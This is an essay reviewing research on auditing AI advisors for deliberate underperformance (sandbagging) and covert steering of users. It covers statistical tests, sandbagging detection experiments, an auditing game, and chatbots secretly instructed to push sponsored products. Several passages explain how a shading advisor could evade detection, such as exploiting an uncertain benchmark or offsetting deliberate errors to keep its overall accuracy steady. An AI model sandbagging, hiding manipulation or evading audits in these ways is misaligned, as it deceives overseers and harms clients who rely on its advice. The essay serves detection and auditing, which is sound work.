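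More can be hidden when the benchmark is uncertain. In *Reliable Deniable Communication*, Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013) studied a channel that carries zeros and ones and randomly flips some of them, much as honest error turns some good recommendations into bad ones. If everyone knows how often the channel flips a digit, Alice can again hide about √n bits. If they know only that the rate lies within some range, she can hide a number of bits proportional to n.

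For example, if the auditor knows only that an honest advisor would be right between 89% and 91% of the time, an advisor capable of 91% could lower its accuracy to 89%. That would add 20,000 failures in a million decisions, or two million in 100 million. With a known benchmark, a test would probably catch 840 added failures in a million decisions. *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) attributes a similar result for radio to the warden's lack of a constant noise level for comparison. An auditor can partly restore the limit on undetected failures by regularly including equally hard decisions on which the advisor has no motive to underperform, because the estimate of honest accuracy then improves as the record grows.

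An advisor may also be able to do better than its benchmark. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) notes that in steganography, a sender who can rewrite the innocent material can hide an amount of information proportional to n, even from a warden who knows exactly what such material normally looks like. Similarly, an advisor that usually makes some careless mistakes could take more care over unimportant contracts to offset its deliberate mistakes on important ones. Its overall accuracy would stay at exactly 90%, and only an auditor who examined the important contracts separately could notice.

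### How often an accusation is right

Bash and colleagues also considered a warden who knows how often Alice transmits. This knowledge helps him but does not remove the square-root limit. The equivalent for an auditor is knowing the base rate of deliberate underperformance.

Suppose one agent in 1,000 deliberately underperforms and an auditor tests 100,000 agents with 80% power. The test catches 80 of the 100 that underperform deliberately. With a 5% false positive rate, it also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 honest agents, so only about 1.6% of its accusations are correct.

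| False positive rate | Honest agents flagged | Shading agents flagged | Accusations that are right | Decisions per group to detect a five-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 80 | 1.6% | 680 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 80 | 44% | 1,490 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 80 | 89% | 1,950 |

The first of these tests gives a wrong verdict on about 5% of agents, while an auditor who never accused anyone would be wrong about only 0.1%. Even the test with a 0.1% false positive rate makes slightly more mistakes than that auditor would. That test may still be worth running, since missing a shading agent could do far more harm than investigating an honest one.

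As the last column of the table shows, making false positives 50 times rarer takes only about 2.2 times as many decisions, and making them 500 times rarer takes less than three times as many. An auditor with plenty of data therefore has little reason to accept a 5% false positive rate.

But these false positive rates allow only for luck. A test can also flag honest agents because their cases are unusually hard and the benchmark doesn't account for it, as happened to the doctors in West Sussex whose patients lived in nursing homes. If the test flags one honest agent in 200 for this reason, the false positive rate cannot fall below about 0.5%, however many decisions the auditor collects. At that rate, only about 14% of accusations are right. Past a certain point, an auditor gains more from checking the benchmark than from collecting more decisions.

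### What counts as one agent

A base rate of one in 1,000 has a clear meaning for doctors or wrestlers, but for AI the unit could be a model, a deployment (the model together with the instructions, tools and data that one company gives it) or a single decision.

The right unit depends on what is suspected. If a developer has trained a model to favour one supplier, the unit is the model, because every copy will probably do the same. If an employee has slipped a biased instruction into one company's system, the unit is the deployment, and other companies' copies of the same model can provide a benchmark. If a client wants to know whether shading spoiled a particular contract, the unit is the decision.

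Copies of one model used by 1,000 companies are not independent agents, because they share any tendency the model has to favour the supplier. Studying them cannot show how common shading is among models. To estimate that, researchers would need many separately developed models, and there are few leading ones. The auditor therefore has to start from a judgement about how likely this particular model is to shade.

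Copies also repeat each other's innocent mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this on questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. On three of its four datasets, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.9. At that correlation, 1,000 copies answering one question provide about as much information as 1.1 independent advisors. If 1,000 companies test their copies on the same contracts and most find the same suspicious gap, their results amount to roughly one independent finding.

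After the researchers subtracted the model's average answer to each question, the remaining differences between its answers were almost uncorrelated. Asking the same question many times therefore works well for learning how a model treats that question, but the auditor needs new questions to learn how it behaves in general. If the 1,000 companies have different contracts, they can pool their results and test the shared model on far more decisions than any one of them could collect.

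Models from different developers resemble each other too, though less closely. The same paper found a correlation of about 0.6 between different models on those three sets. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives the usual correlation for human forecasters as 0.1 to 0.3.

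The problem may grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer, but *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* did not find a higher correlation within model families.

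Because of this similarity, other models tend to do badly on the same contracts, which makes them more useful for measuring how hard a contract is but less useful as independent checks. If several models recommend the favoured supplier, they may all have read the same flattering material, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence that the recommendation is sound.

### Testing many suspicions at once

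An auditor may not know which supplier the advisor favours. If the auditor tests 20 suppliers separately with a 5% false positive rate per test, an honest advisor has a 64% chance of failing at least one test, assuming the tests are independent.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 20 and test each supplier at 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false flag at or below 5%, but each test needs about 1.9 times as many decisions for the same power. Holm's procedure gives the same protection and is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.25%, the next with 5% divided by 19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

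The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.25%, and flags the supplier with that p-value and all those ranked before it. Suppose the three smallest p-values are 0.1%, 0.4% and 0.7%, and the others are large. Holm's procedure flags one supplier, while Benjamini–Hochberg flags all three, because 0.7% is below 0.75%.

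Benjamini–Hochberg is a sensible way to choose suppliers for further investigation, where a few false leads do little harm. It offers less protection to someone who is penalized for any single flag. If the advisor is entirely honest, every flag is false, and the procedure only ensures that few audits produce any flags.

Neither correction works if the auditor leaves out some of the tests. An auditor who looks through 20 suppliers and reports only the test of one with poor results has still made 20 comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, runs every pairwise comparison before it corrects the p-values, so that users cannot correct only for the ones they wish to report.

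### Tests that allow continuous checking

Checking one suspicion repeatedly also produces more false accusations, as it does when monitoring death rates among doctors' patients. An auditor who applies an ordinary 5% test at ten evenly spaced points in a record will flag about 19% of honest advisors. Other people can also press an auditor to stop early. *Safe Testing* (2019) gives the example of a boss who sees promising interim results and insists on ending the experiment.

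The sequential test that could have raised the alarm about Shipman handles repeated checks by comparing two fixed hypotheses. E-values extend repeated checking to much more flexible audits. An e-value is a nonnegative quantity whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true.

An e-value can be thought of as the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the advisor's honesty. The odds on each decision would be fair if the advisor were right 90% of the time. If the gambler bets that the true accuracy is 85%, each failure multiplies the money by 1.5 (0.15 divided by 0.10) and each success multiplies it by 0.944 (0.85 divided by 0.90). If the advisor is honest, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944, which is 1, so the gambler cannot expect to make money.

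If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the gambler's stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α, by Ville's inequality. The auditor can therefore check after every decision and flag the advisor when the stake reaches $20, with a false positive rate of at most 5%. For a rate of 0.1%, the threshold is $1,000.

If the advisor's accuracy is 85%, the stake reaches $20 after about 245 decisions on average and $1,000 after about 565. If its accuracy is 89%, the stake tends to shrink because the gambler is betting on too large a fall in accuracy. A gambler who had bet on 89% would reach $20 after about 5,500 decisions.

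An auditor who does not know how large the fall is can split the dollar among many bets, each on a different size, and add up the results. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) used this approach in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* to detect players who depart from an expected strategy. In one simulation, a predator in a grid world mixed random movement with deliberate chasing in a proportion unknown to the monitor. The time to detection still grew in proportion to 1/ε², where ε was the share of chasing. E-values make it safe to keep checking, but the square-root limit still applies, so an advisor that shades half as much would take about four times as long to detect.

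Gauthier and colleagues also combine e-values with corrections for multiple comparisons. For 20 suppliers, the simple correction raises the threshold from $20 to $400, which roughly doubles the average time to detection. Their version of Benjamini–Hochberg always raises its first alarm at least as early as the simple correction does. One of their methods requires data on what each player would have earned from every other action. For an advisor, this would include how the rejected supplier would have performed, which a company seldom finds out.

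The bets so far assume a known benchmark of 90%. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (Turner, Ly and Grünwald, 2021) develops e-values for comparing two groups when the honest accuracy is unknown. Suppose the auditor checks contracts in pairs, one without a stake and one with a stake, and bets that accuracy is 90% on the first kind and 85% on the second. The auditor's money grows by 23% if the advisor is right on only the first contract, shrinks by 22% if it is right on only the second, and barely changes if it is right on both or wrong on both. The false positive guarantee holds whatever the honest accuracy is, as long as it is the same in both groups.

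In simulations by Turner and colleagues, the standard alternative, Fisher's exact test, lost its guaranteed limit on false positives when researchers could stop whenever they liked. The e-value test kept that limit, and on average needed about as many observations as Fisher's test with a sample size fixed in advance. An auditor still has to be prepared to collect more than the average. Auditors can also multiply e-values from separate audits, even if they ran the second audit because the first looked suspicious.

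Some audits of AI systems already use these methods. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) tests for overcharging by companies that bill for each token, a word or part of a word that a model produces. The same text can be split into tokens in several ways, so a dishonest provider can report a split with more tokens than the model used. For each output, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write that text, and bets that the provider will report more.

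In simulations, the test caught dishonest providers within about 70 outputs, though detection took longer when the provider added fewer tokens. It flagged none of three honest providers in 150 audits of each. The test needs few outputs largely because the auditor has access to the model's probabilities and can calculate an honest benchmark for every output. Nobody can do this for advice on suppliers. The auditor can also use bills that customers saved before the provider knew about the audit, and a company could similarly keep an advisor's past recommendations.

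Other audits compare a model with an earlier version of itself. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) detected changes in toxicity and translation quality with hundreds of prompts. The auditor can set a tolerance so that the test doesn't flag changes too small to matter. The test could show that an update had made an advisor worse, but not that the advisor had been deliberately underperforming from the start.

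*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for when the auditor doesn't know in advance where a system is weak. The auditor uses earlier results to choose each new case, concentrating on the kinds of case where the system seems weakest. The null hypothesis is that the system reaches a minimum accuracy in every group that makes up at least 5% of cases. Zhou and colleagues tried the method on a system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as their housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The auditor learned to sample the weak categories more often, without anyone telling it which they were.

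Some of the audits reached a conclusion after only about 20 cases, but the gaps were large. With a minimum accuracy of 83%, as in the clinical test, a category at 58% falls short by 25 points, and a gambler who bet on exactly that category would reach $20 after about 17 cases. Detecting an advisor that underperforms by one or two points would still take thousands of cases.

The result also depends on how well the auditor searches. When Zhou and colleagues deliberately weakened a system in one subject, auditors with a fixed plan for choosing cases often passed the system. The statistics were correct for what these auditors had found, but they had missed a group that fell below the minimum.

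## Experiments on language models that fail tests on purpose

Sports monitors seldom find out which of their alerts were right. AI researchers can avoid this problem by testing detectors on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately made underperform. Because they know which models these are, they can count how many a detector catches and how many honest models it wrongly flags.

The simplest way to make a model underperform is to tell it to in the prompt. Researchers can also train a model to do badly in certain circumstances without being told to. In a few experiments, researchers only give the model a reason to do badly, such as a note that developers will not release a model that scores too well. A model prompted to fail is following instructions, so it may fail differently from a model with a goal of its own.

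A detector can also succeed for the wrong reason. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* describes one that was meant to find signs of deception inside models but had learned to tell the models apart instead. It caught 89% of sandbagging when the test mixed different models, but only 2% when the honest and sandbagging examples came from the same model.

### Scoring worse than a guesser

Some of the AI experiments borrow methods from clinicians, who have been looking for faked impairment for much longer. *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect in Japan who answered "I do not know" to almost everything, including single-digit sums. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The suspect chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row.

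Someone who could not tell which set was worth more would be wrong half the time, so the probability of ten wrong answers in a row would be (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Someone who knew the answers and avoided them would get all ten wrong every time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1,024, and an examiner who had put the chance of faking at 1% should now raise it to about 91%. The wrong answers also show that the suspect could add up the coins.

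A faker does not have to be wrong every time to be caught. If a test has n questions with two options each, the probability that a guesser gets k or fewer right is

[C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. Another of Tsuji's suspects got five right out of 22, which a guesser would do or fall below less than 1% of the time. On a test of 50 questions, a guesser averages 25 and scores 15 or lower about once in 300 attempts.

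In the Test of Memory Malingering, a widely known test of this kind, people see 50 drawings and then pick which of two drawings they have seen before. According to *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts*, examiners should suspect anyone who scores 45 or less in the second round, a cut-off far above chance. The test is easier than it looks, and fakers wrongly assume that a person with a damaged memory would fail it. This cut-off can catch fakers who stay above chance, but it relies on a benchmark for how real patients perform. Recognizing a below-chance score doesn't require that benchmark, because anyone can calculate the score expected from guessing.

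Many fakers avoid scoring below chance. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that below-chance tests catch 40% to 60% of fakers in laboratory studies and clear about 95% of genuine cases. About 45% to 50% of fakers say they mixed right and wrong answers to look as if they were guessing.

Orthey and colleagues tried to catch this group by counting how often they switched between right and wrong answers. People who try to look random switch about 60% of the time, whereas a guesser switches 50%. Over 100 questions, the difference is about two standard errors. They asked 73 people to fake red-green colour blindness and compared them with simulated guessers. In the standard version of the test, a randomly chosen faker looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen guesser 69% of the time, compared with 50% for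 a useless test. In a version where the colours varied in strength, the figure was 58%, which could have been chance.

### Models that favour certain letters

In April 2026, Jon-Paul Cacioli's *Below-Chance Blindness* tested whether three small language models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini) would score below chance when told to underperform. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects (physics, law, psychology and economics) under four sets of instructions, for 24,000 answers in all. Every question had ten options, so random guessing would average 10%. A score had to be about 6% or lower to count as significantly below chance.

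None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored below chance when the model was told to underperform. The lowest score was 15.6%, from Llama on law. Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction, giving the same answer as before to 61–89% of the questions, depending on the subject. Llama's scores did fall, from 49% to 30% in economics, but largely because it favoured the middle answer letters. It chose E for 32% of its answers and F for 26%, whereas its honest answers were spread almost evenly over the ten letters. On physics questions where E was correct, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points.

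When Cacioli told the models to pick the least likely answer, Qwen scored as low as 2.4% and Phi as low as 3.0%. Both models could find the right answers and avoid them, but did not do so when told only to underperform. Llama stayed above 10% even with the more specific instruction.

Llama may have preferred E and F because the most tempting wrong answers tended to be in those positions. To check this, Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, gave the same three models 2,000 questions with the options in their original order and again with the options rotated. When told to underperform, Llama chose E 51.2% of the time in the original order and 49.9% after the rotation, although the text beside every letter had changed. Its accuracy after the rotation was 72.1% when the right answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at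 A.

Llama's 4.3% score is well below chance, but it does not show that the model was avoiding right answers, because Llama rarely chose A at all. An honest model strongly biased toward other letters could get the same score. An evaluator who uses below-chance scores to detect deliberate failure therefore needs to spread the right answers evenly over the letters.

Llama's answers also depended on the content of the questions. When E was correct, Llama chose it 72.1% of the time, compared with about 50% if it had chosen E half the time regardless of content. Cacioli had also planned to conclude that the model was following position if it kept the same letter on more than half of the questions after the rotation. It did so on only 37.3%, so that test was ambiguous. Llama clearly preferred a few letters overall, but this preference did not determine each answer.

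*Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026) tested six instructions on two Llama models. The most demanding instruction told the model to work out the right answer and then choose a different one. Given this instruction, one model chose the letter I for 99.9% of its answers and the other for 87.4%. Their accuracy was 10% and 13%, about the same as guessing. Both models also chose I every time when given no question.

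These results are a poor guide to today's leading models, which are far more capable and may be able to follow that instruction. A sudden preference for one letter is easy to check for, but a model that can choose plausible wrong answers could underperform without showing one. Cacioli also points out that nobody knows how often other kinds of pressure in a prompt would produce the same pattern in an honest model.

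### Failing the easy questions

Evaluators can also look at which questions a model gets wrong. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used a statistical model from educational testing. It gives the probability that a test-taker of ability θ passes a question as

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the question's difficulty and a measures how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones.

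Suppose a model with an ability of 1 answers two questions with a = 1.5, an easy one of difficulty −1 and a hard one of difficulty 2. It should pass the easy question 95% of the time and the hard one 18% of the time. Passing only the easy question is 90 times as probable as passing only the hard one, though both give the same total score. Repeatedly failing easy questions while passing hard ones suggests that something other than ability is affecting the answers.

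Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the difficulty of safety-test questions from the answers of up to 192 models. They then told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, to make the models look safer than they were. The test used 196 harmful requests, and a model passed by refusing. The cut-off for suspicion would have flagged 10% of ordinary models.

The test caught 90% of cases when the models changed their behaviour on only one category of request, and 97% when they changed it only in response to a trigger phrase. When they changed it on every request, the test caught only 35%. This is another instance of the identification problem, since a model that is more cautious everywhere looks much like one that is naturally cautious.

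A comparison with the model's own past ability flagged 84% of the cases the first test was worst at detecting. Together the two tests caught 94% to 97% of each kind of sandbagging. But the second test needs a record from when the model was behaving normally, and adding this test cannot bring the false positive rate below 10%, so if one model in 100 were sandbagging, at most about 9% of the flags would be correct. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also warn that a model trained specifically to evade the tests might succeed.

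*Same Question, Different Lies* describes a method of asking the same question in several ways. A model that lacks the answer should be wrong in a consistent way, while one that is pretending has to choose how to appear weak each time, and may do so inconsistently. In the study that found one detector was picking up model identity, a method of this kind caught 67% of sandbagging with a false positive rate of 5%.

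### A team that had to find the culprits

The researchers who designed these tests also ran all of them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* divided these roles between two teams of researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. The red team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that were harmless. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, without knowing how many there were.

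In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 and could also train the models. The table shows how likely the team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
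| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one of the five models in the first phase and two in the second. It would have been right about three if it had declared all five harmless. In the first phase it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbagging models. The team's stated percentages may overstate its real confidence, because it had to put at least 90% on a sandbagging model to win.

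The false accusations are at least as informative as the misses. The red team had given two of the harmless models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives or switching languages, which made them look suspicious but did not affect their scores. An automated tool that read Baobab's answers to difficult science questions flagged the model's 49.9% accuracy as a possible sign that it was aiming for a score that was neither too weak nor too strong.

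Yew had no odd habits. It was a copy of a small model that the blue team had as a trusted reference, padded with extra layers that only made it look larger. The blue team expected a larger model to do better, so it interpreted ordinary failures as deliberate. For example, the team found it suspicious that Yew repeated commands that had already failed. As with the West Sussex doctors, the error was in the benchmark for honest performance.

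False positives would matter more outside the game, where sandbagging models may be much rarer than two in five. A developer that acted on such accusations would hold back or retrain many honest models, and would soon have good reason to distrust later warnings. The game does not measure how rare sandbagging is, because the red team chose how many models would sandbag.

Methods that used only the models' outputs did badly. The team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's answers. It also tried more than 16 prompts, including some that should not have helped, such as Bible verses, to see whether any produced a surprising improvement. Several prompts improved the harmless models at least as much as the sandbagging ones. Different models responded to different prompts, so a comparison with the trusted model was misleading. In an easier practice game, where the red team had made little effort to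 win, reading the answers had exposed one of two sandbagging models without any false accusations.

Asking the models directly is no more reliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked several models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B, the ordinary model the red team used to make Cedar and Oak, wrongly answered yes to three of them. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which it used to make Yew, wrongly answered yes to six. Three other ordinary models made no such mistakes.

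The most useful method was to train a model on a single correct answer to a question from the test. This training raised Cedar's scores sharply across several tests, which is how the blue team caught it in the second phase. It would also have raised Oak's score by about 35 points on the one test where Oak was sandbagging, but the team ran out of time to try it. Some honest models also improved, including Baobab, which gained ten points on the science questions, so the team continued to suspect it.

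The researchers therefore recommend that developers use this training to remove any sandbagging before measuring a model's ability, whether or not they can detect it. But the training needs correct answers, which may not exist for some kinds of advice.

The results cannot provide a reliable detection rate because they cover only ten models across both games and one blue team. But they show that a competent team with a good deal of time can do worse than an auditor who accuses nobody.

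### Adding noise to a model

Another method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) made small random changes to the weights. This normally makes a model perform worse. If the model is sandbagging, however, the changes may disrupt the sandbagging before they damage the model's ability, in which case its score goes up.

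Tice and colleagues divided each model's best score with noise by its score without noise. This ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for honest models and ranged from about 1.2 to more than 10 for sandbagging models. A simple classifier based on the ratio was right 96% of the time on models that were not used to build it. The method also worked on Mistral Large, which had only been given a note saying that it would not be released if it did too well at maths. Mistral Large's accuracy on 30 questions rose from 67% to 100% with the best noise.

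The method worked much less well on the models from the auditing game. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where it was not, and the difference was inconsistent. Because the ratio uses the best of many noisy attempts, luck alone will often push it above 1. An auditor would have struggled to choose a cut-off that separated the two kinds of task.

A detector can also perform worse when the model it targets changes. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* that a text-based audit that worked on a fixed model failed after they retrained the model against it.

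### How far an exam resembles advice

The drops in accuracy in these experiments are mostly much larger than an advisor could risk. In the second of Cacioli's studies, Llama's accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%. With a 5% false positive rate, an evaluator could detect a fall of that size 80% of the time using about 120 questions under each instruction. Detecting a fall from 90% to 88% would take about 3,840 decisions in each group.

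The mistakes in these experiments also differ from those an advisor might make. Llama was detectable from the answer letters it favoured because it gave many wrong answers without choosing them carefully. Testing for failures on easy questions would expose an advisor that recommended an obviously bad supplier, but it would provide little evidence against one that sabotaged only close decisions, because honest advisors also make most of their mistakes on those.

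*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* lists its reliance on tasks with clear correct answers as a limitation and suggests that sandbagging may be harder to detect in more open-ended work.

The detection rates therefore probably overstate how often an auditor would catch an advisor that underperforms on purpose. The false accusations are a better guide because they came from mistakes that an auditor of advice could easily repeat, such as expecting too much of an honest model or treating a strange habit as a sign of deliberate underperformance. An auditor also couldn't check a verdict by restoring the model's full performance, as the red team could.

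A closer experiment would train one model to favour one supplier on a small share of close decisions, and a second model in the same way but without the bias. Auditors who did not know which model was biased would need several thousand cases with known answers to have a good chance of identifying it.

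## Experiments on AI advisors that steer people

A sandbagging model worsens its own answers, but an advisor does harm only if someone acts on its advice, and people may check or ignore that advice. Several research teams have therefore instructed AI advisors to push people towards a particular choice and recorded what people chose. Most also looked at whether people noticed. An outcome audit would have to detect the resulting change in people's choices.

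### Business decisions with a misleading assistant

Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) describes an early experiment of this kind. Participants made fictional business decisions based on more information than they could absorb without an AI model's help. Some worked with a model secretly instructed to lead them to the wrong decision without appearing suspicious. Some versions of the model did this more aggressively than others, and a control version did not try to influence anyone. Participants also rated how suspicious the model's behaviour seemed.

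People who worked with the most aggressive version made the correct decision less often, but they also became more suspicious. Many noticed the attempt to steer them or discovered it when they checked the model's work. Others accepted the advice without question, so their mistakes may have come from apathy or too much trust rather than skilful manipulation. The subtler versions had no statistically significant effect.

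A small experiment can easily miss a serious effect, though. Anthropic calls this one small-scale, and its announcement does not give the number of participants, the share who decided correctly or the suspicion ratings. Suppose each group had 50 people and 80% of the control group decided correctly. The experiment would then have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to about 55%. If a subtle model lowered the share to 70%, wrong decisions would rise by half, from 20% to 30%, but the experiment would detect the difference only about one time in five.

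A null result is more informative when it rules out effects above a certain size. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models instructed to argue for one side moved people's political views, while a model's natural slant had no significant effect. The confidence interval for the natural slant excluded the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Anthropic's result has no such interval, so it is compatible with subtle models doing anything from no harm to a good deal of harm.

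Google DeepMind later ran much larger experiments on its Gemini 3 Pro model, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. It reported some of the results in the model card, the document that accompanies a release, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account. In one task, American participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, discussed the choice with the model, which had a hidden instruction to favour one fund, and then divided the money again.

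One version of the model had the hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. Another had the same goal but was instructed only not to deceive anyone or invent facts. This version is closer to a shading advisor, which can steer people by choosing which true things to emphasise. A control group read cards that also favoured one of the funds.

Both versions reversed people's preferences between the funds more often than the cards did, and the two versions did not differ significantly. On public policy, both versions also influenced people more than the cards did. For the choice between two food supplements, only the version with manipulative tactics reversed more preferences than the cards. The cards were one-sided too, so the model's effect relative to balanced advice may be larger than these comparisons show.

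In the policy experiments, the version instructed to use manipulative tactics did so in 30.3% of its responses, and the other version did so in 8.8%. But how often the AI used these tactics did not consistently predict how many people changed their minds. An auditor who searched transcripts for manipulative language could therefore miss effective steering.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Most experiments on steering last one session and cover a topic the researchers choose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

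Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points.

If the three groups were about equal in size, the standard error of a difference between two of them would be roughly two percentage points, or somewhat less after adjusting for people's earlier views. The covert chatbot may therefore have had no effect or an effect of a few points, but an effect near 21 points is very unlikely. This is much better evidence that any effect is small than Anthropic's null result is.

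Covert advice about purchases could still be more powerful, because a purchasing advisor gives its opinion on every contract, whereas the chatbot could argue only when economic policy came up, which may not have been often. Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. But a client who asks which supplier to choose has already invited the advisor to persuade them.

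Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more broadly that persuasion in experiments has not carried over to the real world. He cites a study in which leading models moved people's views about five points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, and contrasts it with the lack of evidence that AI is persuading people outside experiments. If AI were regularly shifting opinions by 20 points, someone would probably have noticed. But a one-point shift could not be detected without a comparison group, so the lack of evidence is only weak evidence against effects that small.

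### Chatbots with something to sell

Companies have a reason to steer customers. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test of 23 leading models. When gently encouraged to in their instructions, most of the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. The test did not measure whether customers would have followed the advice.

In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had participants discuss two products with a shopping assistant based on GPT-4, which had instructions to steer them subtly towards one. The researchers varied which product it favoured, and estimated that about 36% of participants would have chosen differently if it had favoured the other. The steering also significantly affected the choices of the roughly 61% who noticed it.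 The purchases were hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by going along with the assistant.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people considered hypothetical problems with one good option and three harmful ones. In the financial problems, people who talked to an AI agent with a hidden motive switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases, compared with 28.3% for a neutral agent. The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%. Giving the agent psychological tactics made little difference, which fits the results for Gemini's fund advice.

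*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books it showed as sponsored, so uninfluenced readers should have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time, which is a more reliable benchmark for honest advice than most audits have.

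Readers chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time when they used an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books at the top. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, the share was 26.8%. It rose to 61.2% when the chatbot was told to persuade people to choose sponsored books. When readers were also warned and the sponsored books were labelled, the share was 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant drop.

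When the chatbot was instructed to hide its persuasion, the share fell to 40.7%. Concealment therefore reduced the chatbot's effect, relative to the neutral chatbot, from 34 percentage points to 14. Salvi and colleagues randomly assigned each chatbot user one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found no significant differences between the models.

The chatbots often promoted sponsored books by making the others sound worse, either adding warnings about them or describing them briefly and flatly. Descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer in the open version and 29 words longer in the covert version. The neutral chatbot's language was almost the same for both groups of books. An auditor who knew which books were sponsored could look for this gap in the transcripts, even if each description seemed reasonable by itself.

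Measuring customer satisfaction would not have exposed the steering. Participants could exchange their book for one dollar, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion, so most people who had wanted their book still wanted it. The sponsored books were a random selection and presumably no worse than the others on average, so an auditor who looked only for bad purchases would have found little evidence of steering.

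### Whether people notice

Only 22.3% of readers who used the openly persuasive chatbot and 14.6% of those who used the covert one reported any bias. These reports would be even less useful to an auditor than the figures suggest, because other results in the paper imply that about 10% of readers who used the neutral chatbot also reported bias. Readers were therefore only about 1.5 times as likely to report bias with the covert chatbot as with the neutral one.

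An auditor would need to survey roughly 660 users of each chatbot to detect this difference in complaints, but would need only about 180 users of each if they compared what people chose. The auditor could therefore detect the steering fairly easily from customers' combined choices, even though few customers noticed it.

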